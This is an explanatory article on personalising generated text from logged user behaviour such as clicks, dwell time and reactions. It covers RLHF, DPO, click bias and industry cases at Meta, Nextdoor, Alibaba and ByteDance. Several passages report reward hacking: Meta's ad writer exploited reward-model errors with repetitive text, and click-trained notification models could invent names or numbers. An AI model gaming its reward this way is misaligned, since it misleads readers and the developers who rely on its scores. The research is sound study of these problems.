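# Personalising generated text from implicit user feedback rather than curated preference data

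## How logged behaviour differs from curated preference data

Personalising generated text from implicit user feedback means training a language model, or steering its output, based on what people do with the text they receive. A language model is a program that writes by predicting the next word or piece of a word. It is first trained on huge amounts of existing text, which makes it good at continuing a passage but not especially good at answering a question. Companies therefore train it further on evidence of what people prefer. This is usually curated preference data, which recruited annotators produce by comparing outputs and picking the better one under written guidelines. A company with a running product can also use its log of what ordinary users click, read, buy, accept, rewrite or ignore. Logged behaviour that developers treat as a sign of preference is called an implicit signal.

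Logged behaviour costs almost nothing to collect, keeps growing, and comes from the people the product is for, but it is much harder to interpret than curated preference data. Researchers studying search engines and recommender systems had largely worked out the reasons before anyone trained a chatbot.

### Training on annotators' comparisons

The standard way to use curated data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes three steps. Developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and Lambert describes its role as teaching the model style and subtle preferences that are hard to write down as rules.

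OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the standard example of a model trained on curated preference data. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors using a screening test, wrote instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors wrote example answers, which were used to begin training the model to follow instructions. They then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers at a time, for some 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Two contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, so even curated data contains disagreement about which answer is better.

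The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Fitting it requires some rule that links numbers to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) across all the pairs. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score for a prompt leaves them unchanged, and a score has no meaning by itself.

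In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards higher scores. Without a brake, it would drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, because the reward model has only ever met answers of the kind the starting model writes. So the objective includes a penalty:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

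Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of its starting point. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(text) / π₀(text)) over texts generated by π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as π gives more probability to texts that π₀ would rarely produce. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty also preserves variety, since without it a model can collapse to a single high-scoring answer.

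One shortcut is best-of-N, in which the system generates N candidate texts, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. A product can do this live, which means generating N times as much text, or developers can train the language model on the selected texts. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used four candidates per prompt at Meta. Increasing N selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly, including texts it overrates.

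Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model. For any given reward, the objective above has a known best solution, in which π(text) is proportional to π₀(text) × exp(r(text) / β). Turned around, this makes the reward equal to β log(π(text) / π₀(text)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that extra term cancels. Developers can then fit the language model straight to the pairs by minimising:

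−log σ( β log[π(winner) / π₀(winner)] − β log[π(loser) / π₀(loser)] )

Put plainly, training raises the probability of the preferred text, relative to where it started, by more than that of the rejected one.

RLHF worked well for OpenAI, whose contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. But Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these preferences came from "mostly our labelers and researchers". Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who knew what they wanted, while the contractors had to guess it from the prompt.

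### What a product records

Clicks are the simplest behaviour to log, since a person either follows the link or does not. Dwell time, which is how long a text stays open or on screen, measures attention more directly than approval. Purchases are closer to what a seller wants, but they are so rare that Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used clicks as a proxy instead in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. Programming assistants record when a programmer accepts a suggestion into the file. Edits are more informative, because comparing the draft with the version a person sends shows which words that person rejected.

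In a chat, the user's next message can be a complaint, a correction, a thank-you or a change of subject. The user may also return the next day or the next month. These return visits matter most to the business and are the hardest to attribute to any particular sentence. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term outcomes can be much harder to model than a reaction to one message.

A thumbs-up or a heart is hard to place in this list. It is strictly explicit feedback because the user means it as a rating, but like a click it is quick, optional and unpaid. Papers also define explicit and implicit differently. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, count the thumbs-up button on a television recorder as explicit, while Han and colleagues call a heart on a chatbot's message implicit. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language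 Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, call a preference implicit when people show it by choosing between texts but never put it into words, even if they made those choices as annotators. Below, "reaction" means the deliberate tap, and "implicit signal" means behaviour that the user did not intend as a rating.

| | Curated comparisons | Logged behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies it | Recruited annotators, often after a screening test | Whoever uses the product |
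| Cost | Wages, training and supervision for every judgment | Close to nothing per record once the logging exists |
| Volume | Tens of thousands of prompts for InstructGPT; grows with the budget | Up to millions of records a day; grows with use |
| Density | A judgment on nearly every item sent out | Uneven: each advert shown yields a click or no click, while about one message in a thousand on Meta's assistant gets a heart |
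| Noise | Moderate; InstructGPT's contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons | High in any single record, lower in large averages |
| Alternatives compared | Yes, side by side, for the same prompt | Seldom; most users see one text |
| Control over quality | Screening, guidelines, dismissal | Filtering after the fact |
| Openness to gaming | Limited; the annotators are few and known | Wide; anybody can click, and a text can bait clicks without being any use |
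| What it reveals about individuals | Little about the users, since annotators judge for strangers | A running record of each user's habits |

The main difficulty in training on logs is that Bradley–Terry and DPO both need a winner and a loser for the same prompt, while a log typically contains one text and one outcome. Jiang and colleagues worked around this by pairing adverts that differed only in their wording and treating the one with more clicks as the winner. Instead of using pairs, Han and colleagues fitted a model that predicts whether a reply will get a heart.

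The last row instead favours logged behaviour, because an annotator's comparisons, however tidy or numerous, will not show that a particular customer dislikes bullet points.

### Search results and television programmes

Learning from logged behaviour began with search engines. In 2002 Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, observed that people rarely agree to rate results, while logs already record their clicks at practically no cost. But clicks were hard to interpret. He cited figures from a university search engine that had run three ranking methods. Human judges found clear differences in quality between the three, yet the average position of the clicked link was nearly the same for all of them, between 6.0 and 6.3. This is because people look at the top of the list and click on the most promising link there, even when the results are poor.

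Joachims treated clicks as comparisons between search results. Suppose a user reads the results from the top and clicks on links 1, 3 and 7. They saw link 2 and passed over it, so link 3 is probably better than link 2, though not necessarily good. Likewise, link 7 is probably better than links 2, 4, 5 and 6. Each pair has a winner and a loser, the same kind of data that annotators were later paid to produce for RLHF. A ranking system that Joachims trained on a couple of hundred such examples outperformed Google for the group of users it had learned from.

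Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a television recommender system using only records of who watched what. They pointed out that the amount a user watches a programme indicates how confident we can be that they like it, not how much they like it. Somebody may watch a favourite film once and a tolerable series every week. They therefore derived a preference and a confidence from each observation. Let r be how many times a user watched a programme, with 0.7 standing for 70% of one showing. The preference p is 1 if r is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence in that preference is c = 1 + αr, and they found that α = 40 worked well. A programme the user never watched still counts as a weak "no", with the minimum confidence of 1, and each further viewing strengthens the "yes".

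The system then finds a vector, a short list of numbers, for each viewer and each programme. It chooses the vectors so that multiplying a viewer's vector by a programme's vector gives a result close to p, giving more weight to errors where c is high. It recommends the programmes with the largest products. Each viewer has their own vector, so each gets a different list.

### Why logs mislead

A user can only respond to what the system shows, which can badly mislead a naive analysis of the logs. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Recommendations as Treatments*, using a table of film ratings in which they had filled in every entry. They hid about 95% of the entries, imitating real data, in which low ratings are scarce because people mostly watch and rate films they expect to like. Then they compared two flawed predictors. The first predicted five stars for some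 one-star films. The second made the same number of mistakes on four-star films, so its errors were smaller. Across the full table, the first was off by an average of 0.102 stars and the second by 0.026. On the visible ratings alone, the first appeared better, with an estimated error of 0.011 against 0.173. Few of the one-star ratings were visible, so most of the first predictor's mistakes were hidden.

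Clicks also depend on a result's position. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of Cornell students while they searched with Google. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked far more on the first. To check whether the first was simply better, the researchers had judges rate the results separately, then looked at cases where a student clicked just one of the top two. The first link got 19 of 20 such clicks when the judges preferred it, while the second got only 2 of 7 when they preferred that one. In some sessions the researchers secretly swapped the two links, and the top position still drew 10 of 17 clicks when the better link was below it. They called this trust bias. They also found that students given a reversed list clicked on worse results on average, so a click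 also depends on the other results shown.

These are small numbers from a couple of dozen undergraduates, but the same study contains the best argument for using logs. When the researchers turned clicks into preference pairs by the skipped-link rule, the pairs matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, while the judges matched one another 89.5% of the time. That gap of about nine points is a small drawback, since logs supply millions of data points for free.

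*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) describes a flaw in the rule. Users can only skip links ranked above the one they click, so every preference pair contradicts the current ranking, and a system that learns from these pairs tends to reverse its own order.

A lack of feedback is even harder to interpret. Someone who did not watch a programme may dislike it, may never have heard of it, or may have been out that evening. Actions can be just as unclear. Hu and colleagues mention that a buyer may be choosing a gift and that a viewer may be asleep in front of the television. In chat, when a user doesn't respond to a reply, it may have solved their problem or driven them away, and the log looks the same in both cases.

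The people who do respond are also not a representative sample. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% of the messages retried a request with some correction or clarification, and 1.25% offered praise. Satisfied users mostly leave without commenting. Reactions are biased in a different way, because Meta's heart reactions are concentrated in emotional and personal conversations. A reward model trained on either messages or reactions therefore learns the habits of the users who give feedback, in the situations where they give it.

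### Correcting for who saw what

The commonest trap in comparing texts comes from who receives which one. Suppose a company has two versions of a message, A and B, and two sorts of user. Frequent users click on A 10% of the time and on B 12%. Rare users click on A 2% of the time and on B 3%. B is better for everybody. But an earlier version of the system had come to favour A for frequent users, so the log looks like this:

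| | Frequent users | Rare users | Everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 90 clicks from 900 | 2 clicks from 100 | 92 from 1,000 (9.2%) |
| Text B | 12 clicks from 100 | 27 clicks from 900 | 39 from 1,000 (3.9%) |

In the totals, text A appears to win by more than two to one, even though it is the worse text. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. The totals mostly reflect how many frequent users each text reached. A reward model trained on them would learn to score A higher, the next system would show A more often, and A would keep appearing to win in the log.

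One solution is to randomise with an A/B test, a live experiment that assigns users at random to different versions of a product. Each text then reaches about 500 frequent and 500 rare users. A collects 50 + 10 = 60 clicks, or 6.0%, and B collects 60 + 15 = 75, or 7.5%. The drawback is that half the users get the worse text while the test runs. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel make the same complaint about shuffling search results, which degrades the service while it lasts.

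The other cure works on the old log. Inverse-propensity weighting divides each click by the probability that this user would have seen this text, its propensity. Frequent users saw A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and for rare users the figures are the other way round. So:

A: (90 / 0.9 + 2 / 0.1) / 2,000 = (100 + 20) / 2,000 = 6.0%

B: (12 / 0.1 + 27 / 0.9) / 2,000 = (120 + 30) / 2,000 = 7.5%

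Weighting corrects for events missing from the log. An event that enters the log a tenth of the time counts ten times when it does enter, so on average it counts once. Schnabel and colleagues borrowed the idea from medicine, where researchers face the same problem when doctors give a drug mainly to certain patients. On the film ratings, weighting recovered the true errors of both predictors, matching the randomised result.

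Weighting makes the estimate less precise. B's estimate depends heavily on 12 clicks from frequent users, each of which counts ten times. With three fewer of those clicks, it would have been 6.0%, the same as A's. The standard error of B's weighted estimate is about 1.6 percentage points, against 0.8 in the randomised test with the same number of displays. If the system had never shown B to frequent users, there would be no data from them to weight. The method therefore needs every propensity to be above zero and known. A company that chose its displays by a recorded rule can look the propensities up. Otherwise it must estimate them, and the estimates will be wrong if something that nobody logged influenced both who saw a text and who clicked.

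Weighting also corrects only the clicks. *Non-Clicks Mean Irrelevant?* (2020) identifies this gap in earlier work on search. When a system learns by comparing clicked pages with unclicked ones, it still treats a relevant page that nobody clicked as the worse of the pair, whatever weight the clicked page has.

The difficulty grows with generated text because most texts have exactly one reader. A search engine ranks existing pages that many users see, but a chatbot writes a new reply every time, so there is no feedback from other readers to draw on. Developers have to either rely on a reward model to generalise from similar texts or run an experiment on whole models, where random assignment is straightforward.

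### One model for everybody, or different text for each reader

All of these corrections estimate which text does better on average. That suits shared tuning, where a company pools everybody's feedback and changes one model for all, but it is the wrong thing to measure if tastes differ. If rare users in the example clicked on A 4% of the time, with the other numbers unchanged, B would still have the higher overall click rate, at 7.5% to A's 7.0%. A company that then showed B to everybody would be giving its rare users the text they like less.

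Standard RLHF assumes that every person has the same chance of preferring a to b. Li and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted under this assumption gives estimates that match the share of people who prefer each answer. If 60% of people prefer a long answer and 40% a short one, the model gives the long answer a 60% chance of being better. That estimate is further from the minority's preference than from the majority's, and the gap widens as the majority grows.

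RLHF can turn a modest majority preference among the people who supplied the data into a near-uniform style for everybody. If 60% of them prefer long answers, the Bradley–Terry model implies a reward gap of log(0.6 / 0.4), about 0.41. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that writes long and short answers equally often, the solution of the RLHF objective given earlier favours long answers by exp(0.41 / 0.1), or roughly 58 to 1, so the trained model should write the long version 98% of the time. It would keep the original 60–40 split only at β = 1.

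Splits of this size occur among real users. Jin and colleagues used a language model to infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their histories. Half preferred expansive answers, 36% preferred concise ones, and the rest showed no clear preference.

Per-user adaptation makes the output depend on who is reading. One way to do this is with a written profile. Jin and colleagues summarise a person's past conversations in a few sentences and give the model the summary with the prompt, both in training and in use. Another way is with a user vector, as in the television recommender. Li and colleagues give each user a vector made of a shared component plus a personal offset, and train these together with the language model. A product can also keep a memory of earlier exchanges or maintain separate model weights for each person, which is more expensive.

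One way to distinguish personalisation from shared tuning is to send the same request many times from two accounts with different histories and check whether the answers differ systematically. By that test, the two Meta projects behind the heart reactions and the Facebook adverts are shared tuning. Both used feedback from very large numbers of people, but neither trained its model to write differently for different readers.

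The distinction is slightly less clear for new users. A person with no history has no offset, so Li and colleagues' system uses the common vector and writes for the average user until that person has some history.

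## Advertisements and email subject lines trained on clicks

Advertising copy suits this kind of training unusually well because thousands of people may see the same line, so a company can compare its click-through rate (clicks divided by views) with another line's. Meta trained a model called AdLlama on such comparisons for Facebook, and Jiang and colleagues published the results in July 2025. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, had used clicks to choose its email subject lines two years earlier.

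### Turning old adverts into a reward model

Text Generation, a feature in Meta's Ads Manager, suggests rewrites of an advertiser's text. The advertiser can edit the suggestions, ignore them, or run up to five texts. The feature launched in November 2023 with Llama 2 Chat 7B, an open-weight language model with seven billion parameters, which Meta had trained further to imitate a larger model's rewrites. A second version was also trained to imitate rewrites by contractors, who followed instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". Meta did not use click data to train either version.

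Meta had that information because advertisers had long been testing several hand-written texts for the same advert, with the same image, title and audience settings. Jiang and colleagues took English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each and paired texts from the same advert, counting the one with the higher click-through rate as the winner. They then fitted a reward model to the roughly 7 million pairs using the Bradley–Terry rule. They call the whole procedure reinforcement learning with performance feedback.

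They also tried a simpler "pointwise" reward model, which takes one text and predicts its click-through rate. It was worse at ranking similar texts, probably because most of the variation in click-through rates has nothing to do with wording. If estate agents' adverts get 1% and restaurants' adverts get 5%, a model fitted to raw rates can become fairly accurate just by recognising restaurants, but that doesn't help it rank different wordings of the same estate agent's advert. Pairing two texts for the same advert removes the effects of the trade, the image and the intended audience.

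The pairs are still noisy. A text with 2,000 views and a click-through rate of 3.1% gets about 62 clicks. If one text is 10% better than the other, the worse one will still get more clicks by chance in roughly three such pairs out of ten. The pairs may also be biased. Meta's testing tool looks for the best-performing text during the test rather than only splitting views at random, so two texts for one advert may have reached different people. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in clicks to the text, which is correct only if the two audiences were alike.

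In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how much the number of views matters at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. They assigned product titles to shoppers at random, built preference pairs from the results and trained separate models on products with few, moderate and many views. On a common test set, the model trained on products with 100 views or fewer identified the better title 52.3% of the time, barely above chance, compared with 57.6% for the model trained on products with more than 500 views. To compensate, they ran the same experiment twice in parallel. Pairs in which the same title won both times got full weight in training, and the rest got half.

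Meta's reward model was about 57% accurate on pairs it had not seen. This is only slightly better than chance, but it is usable because training averages over many scores, so random errors largely cancel out. Consistent errors remain, and they caused problems in the next step.

### Training the writer

Jiang and colleagues trained the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the model in small, capped steps. The objective was:

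maximise: average of [ r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀) − α × length(y) ]

Here x is the advertiser's text, y is the rewrite, and length(y) is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the rewrite. The first two terms are the RLHF objective, with clicks in place of annotators' judgments. The third term is included because the model tended to write overly long texts without it.

PPO reliably raised the scores, but after a certain number of steps the texts got worse, with irrelevant or repetitive passages, despite the KL penalty. The language model had started to exploit mistakes in the reward model, which is known as reward hacking. The team dealt with this by choosing an earlier version of the language model. They selected it using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human comparisons, so the method still needed some human judgment to decide when to stop,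 although clicks were meant to replace annotators.

### The ten-week test

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either AdLlama or the second imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher in the AdLlama group, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1% in the other group (p = 0.0296).

The uncertainty is considerable. The regression works with the logarithm of the click-through rate and gives AdLlama a coefficient of 0.0651 with a standard error of 0.0299. The 95% interval is therefore:

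0.0651 ± 1.96 × 0.0299, or 0.0065 to 0.1237

The data are compatible with a gain of anywhere from 0.7% (e^0.0065 ≈ 1.007) to 13% (e^0.1237 ≈ 1.132). The regression adjusts for each advertiser's earlier click-through rate, budget, line of business and other factors. Without adjustment, the pooled click-through rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a gain of 13%. The effect looks reliably positive, but its size is uncertain.

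Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, an average of 19.9 each against 16.8, while the number of adverts stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. But Meta's delivery system chooses among an advert's variations, so having more of them could raise click-through even if no single text were any better. The measured rate also covers everything the advertiser created during the test, including text written by hand. The 6.7% increase is therefore the effect of giving an advertiser the tool, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of it came from better wording.

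The researchers also did not measure whether the texts were truthful, whether readers were glad they had clicked, or whether anybody bought anything. The advertiser has to approve each text, which should catch some false claims, although an advertiser may accept a flattering exaggeration. Jiang and colleagues describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. That would follow if the extra visitors bought as often as the others, but if they were only curious, an advertiser who pays by the click would be paying more for the same sales.

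### Why clicks and not purchases

Jiang and colleagues used clicks instead of purchases because purchases are so rare. Suppose 100,000 people see a text, 3.1% of them click, and 2% of those who click buy something. That gives 3,100 clicks and 62 purchases. The random error in such a count is about its square root, which is about 56 clicks, or 2%, and 8 purchases, or 13%. Measuring purchases as precisely as clicks would take fifty times as many views, or 5 million per text. At the 2,000 views that Meta required for its pairs, a text would have led to about one purchase, and chance would have decided most comparisons between texts.

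The Japanese marketplace Mercari had the same problem with a much larger sample. *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (Jobson, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that emailed more than a million users who had not opened the app for a week. Half received a title from a fixed template, and half received one that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had written about the items in their email. Taps on those items rose by 24%, far more than chance could explain. Purchases through the emails rose by 45%, but this increase was not statistically significant. Its z-value of 1.29 implies a standard error of about 35 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 23% to more than a doubling. Purchases across the whole marketplace did not rise. Purchases were uncommon even in the online retail field experiments in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*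 (2025), which measured them directly and had average conversion rates between 0.2% and 9%.

Developers have nevertheless begun to train on sales, usually predicted rather than actual ones. In *RELATE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese search company Baidu rewarded a model for the predicted probability that a reader would click on an advert and then convert, meaning take the action the advertiser wants, such as buying. One network learns to predict both clicks and conversions, so the plentiful click data can help it predict the scarcer conversions. In a live test, the system's conversion rate was 9.19% above that of an older production model. A model trained by imitation had gained 5.25% over the same baseline, so reinforcement learning added about 3.7% over imitation alone. Wang and colleagues give no margin of error for either measured gain.

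They also added the rewards one at a time and recorded the results after 150 training steps. "Semantic quality" in the table covers correctness, relevance and compliance with advertising rules.

| Rewards in training | Predicted conversion rate | Diversity | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| The above, plus conversions | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
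| The above, plus diversity | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| The above, plus semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| The same rewards, with some penalties aimed at individual words | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Adding the conversion reward more than tripled the predicted conversion rate, but the texts became more repetitive and less accurate. When the researchers also rewarded variety and accuracy, less than a quarter of the increase remained, so most of it had come from texts that an advertiser would not want to publish. Because these rates are predictions rather than actual sales, it is unclear whether misleading or irrelevant adverts sell better or the predictor overrates them. Either way, training on sales still requires separate quality checks. *Interactor* (2026), a system for writing descriptions in search adverts, likewise combines predicted click-through with quality rewards.

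Barro, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Marrying Pricing and Advertising with LLMs*, train an advert-writing model on individual purchases and set the price at the same time. The seller shows a buyer a generated advert with a price, and receives that price if the buyer accepts and nothing otherwise. A single sale is a very noisy reward, so a second model, the critic, estimates how likely a purchase is for each combination of text and price. The writing model learns from the difference between the revenue an advert brought in and the critic's average estimate for the other adverts in the batch. Revenue rose by 5% to 6% in three of four simulated markets. It rose by 56% in the fourth, where the researchers had programmed the buyers to respond to a particular feature of the text and the model learned to include it more often. All the buyers were simulated, and their tastes stayed fixed while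 the model learned, whereas real customers' tastes would probably change.

### Nextdoor's subject lines

Nextdoor emails its users individual posts by their neighbours, and the subject line used to be the first few words of the post. In *Let AI Entertain You*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) tried subject lines written by ChatGPT, which did worse. One post began "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". ChatGPT's version, "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", is more informative but reads like marketing, and its click-through rate was 56% of the original's. In live tests, ChatGPT's subject lines reduced the number of user sessions by 6.5%. Instructing it to extract the most interesting part of the post without rewriting anything cut the loss to 2.8%.

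Those tests also produced training data, because for each post some users had received the opening words and others ChatGPT's line. Zeng and colleagues kept the posts with at least 300 emails sent and a difference in click-through of more than 10%, and used the resulting 50,000 or so examples to train a small GPT-3 model as a reward model. From then on, the reward model scored both lines for each new post, and the system sent the higher-scoring one. The researchers report that sessions rose by 1%, weekly active users by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1% compared with always using the opening words, but they give no margins of error.

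The reward model mostly served to reject ChatGPT's subject lines. When it chose ChatGPT's line, it was right 67% of the time, but it found only 37% of the cases in which ChatGPT's line was better. The clearest successes came when a post opened with a greeting. From one that began "Good morning neighbors.", ChatGPT extracted "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car", which won. Nextdoor sends each post to 600 people on average, and the click data don't show whether the author wanted that sentence sent so widely.

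Best-of-N at N = 5 raised the reward model's average score to 1.42 times the single-candidate score, but Zeng and colleagues found no further gain in live use. They suspect that a technical difference in how this experiment stored its results added noise. The result would also be expected if best-of-N was selecting candidates that the reward model overrated.

Nextdoor's pointwise reward model was slightly more accurate than its pairwise one, at 66.9% against about 65%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Meta's results, because the two companies meant different things by "pointwise". Meta's pointwise model predicted a raw click-through rate, while Nextdoor's predicted whether a subject line had beaten the alternative for the same post, so the post's popularity didn't affect the labels. Comparing texts that differ only in wording seems to matter much more than the form of the model.

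A later study at the Chinese video app Kuaishou, *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025), fits this reading. It found raw click rates unsuitable for judging notifications because they depend so much on the popularity of the video's creator. The researchers randomly sent different notifications for the same video and trained a pairwise reward model on the results. The model picked the notification with the higher click rate 74% of the time overall, and 70% of the time when the two rates were closest. Their system generates notifications in several styles, such as suspense or practical advice, and sends the one with the highest score. Click-through rose by 14% where it replaced an earlier system's texts.

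Bie and colleagues also experimented with reinforcement learning but decided not to use it for now. People are much more likely to click on a notification that mentions a celebrity or a specific number, so a model trained to maximise clicks can learn to add names and numbers that are not in the video. Choosing among finished candidates may still let through an invented detail, but it is safer because it does not train the generator to invent more.

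Alibaba did train its generator. As at Nextdoor, a language model with only a prompt did badly: its product titles drew 9.8% fewer clicks than the sellers' own. Chen, Ren and colleagues measured a 4.8% gain in clicks over the human titles after DPO on the weighted pairs, in a two-week test on 5% of traffic. At full scale, the gain was 1.1% in clicks and 1.0% in revenue per thousand views. If the platform charges advertisers by the click, the revenue gain doesn't show that the extra clicks led to purchases, because revenue would rise with clicks whether or not anyone bought anything.

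### Average taste and the individual reader

Like AdLlama, Nextdoor's system uses shared tuning, because it chooses a single subject line for each post. Zeng and colleagues list personalisation as future work.

Facebook users may nonetheless see different wording, because the delivery system chooses among an advert's variations. *Meta's New AI Arsenal for Advertisers*, a guide by the marketing company Mobvista, describes the system as predicting the most effective text for each impression (each time an advert appears on someone's screen). Meta also offers variations written for particular personas. *Tailor Text Variations to Personas*, by Jon Loomer, who trains Facebook advertisers, gives "busy digital marketers" as an example. The delivery system, not the persona, still determines who sees each variation.

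Writing for the average reader and then selecting for the individual can work against each other. Suppose an advert has three possible texts and its audience consists of equal numbers of parents and other readers, with these assumed click-through rates:

| | Parents | Other readers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| Text B | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Text C | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

If everybody must see the same text, C is best. If the delivery system can tell the two groups apart, it can show A to parents and B to the rest and reach 5%. But a reward model trained on average click-through ranks C first, so training against it makes the generator less likely to write A or B. The delivery system then has only variations of C to choose from. Jiang and colleagues say future work should consider the diversity of adverts across the platform.

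The alternative is to give the writing model information about the reader. 404 Media's *The Future of Advertising Is AI Generated Ads That Are Directly Personalized* quotes Mark Zuckerberg telling investors to expect a system that generates adverts "personalized in different ways" for different people. ByteDance already uses a version of this for search adverts on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Its system, described in *HLLM-Creator* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2025), uses three language models in sequence. The first turns the title of each advert a person has clicked on into a vector. The second condenses up to 500 of these vectors into one vector for the person. The third writes a new title from that vector, the original title and the product's selling points. A reader who cares about quality of life might get a title about health, while another reader gets one about value for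 money.

Writing a title for every combination of person and advert would cost too much, so ByteDance sorts its hundreds of millions of users into 256 groups of roughly a million people each and writes for each group's average vector. For each advert, the system writes titles for the five groups that match it best. It also writes another title for the top group, taking likely search terms into account. The new titles then compete with the existing ones each time the advert appears. Chen, Chi and colleagues found that when a personalised title won, click-through was 1.8% higher than in a control group that saw the next-best title.

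That comparison does not show that the personalisation worked. Adding any reasonable new title to the competition should raise click-through a little, because the system uses it only where it predicts more clicks. A better test, which the live experiment did not include, would show one group's title to another group and check whether clicks fall. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026), a review of generated notifications, similarly recommends that companies test the writing separately from targeting, ranking and timing.

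Clicks also have a different role here than at Meta. The model uses them as information about the reader, not as a reward for writing a good title. Chen, Chi and colleagues had no personalised adverts to train on, so they generated some with a larger language model and discarded about three-quarters because they contained made-up details. A quarter of the finished model's titles still failed the same check, and a further filter removes bad titles before the public sees them.

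Kuaishou has since built a system, described in *PushDualGen* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which a small language model uses a person's click history to output a code for a video they might like, followed by a notification for it. In a test on about 150 million users, the dislike rate fell by 38% and the share of videos that people properly watched rose by 8.5%. These gains come from the choice of video. The system can skip writing the notification text, and the test did not measure the text's effect.

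## Reading time, mouse movement and gaze as signs of preference

People click before they read, so a click mostly reflects the title or subject line. A chatbot's answer has no subject line and often nothing to click. The remaining signals are how long the answer stays on screen, how far the reader scrolls, where the mouse moves and, if there is a camera, where the reader looks. Search researchers have studied time on screen, or dwell time, for more than twenty years, with mixed results.

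### Dwell time in search

Search researchers commonly count a click as satisfying if the searcher stays on the page for at least 30 seconds. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) tested dwell time on 3,204 clicks, half of which human judges considered satisfying. Dwell time alone classified 56.8% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges thought one searcher had left dissatisfied after 55 seconds on a page about abdominal aortic aneurysms, and another had left satisfied after 19 seconds on a page about what to serve with chicken parm.

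Kim and colleagues then used 91,000 other clicks to estimate how long satisfied and dissatisfied visits last on different kinds of page. They counted a visit as dissatisfied if the searcher went on to rephrase the query. Satisfaction became the more likely explanation only after about 160 seconds on easy pages and more than 200 on difficult ones. Comparing each visit with the typical times for similar pages raised accuracy to 70%. Information about the page probably accounts for part of that gain, because a model given the query and the page but not the dwell time reached 73.7%. Adding the raw dwell time to that model made no significant difference.

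Reading time varies between readers as well as between pages. Kelly and Belkin (2004), in *Display time as implicit feedback*, followed seven people for fourteen weeks and found "no general, direct relationship between display time and usefulness". White and Kelly (2006), in *A Study on the Effects of Personalization and Task Information on Implicit Feedback Performance*, used the same seven people's logs and found that setting different time thresholds for different tasks improved search results, but setting a different threshold for each person made them worse. One of the seven had rated only 72 pages, so some personal thresholds may have been based on very little data. However, Hassan and White (2013), in *Personalized Models of Search Satisfaction*, used logs from a large commercial search engine and found that models fitted to individuals or to groups of searchers predicted satisfaction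 better than one model for everybody.

### Time spent on a generated answer

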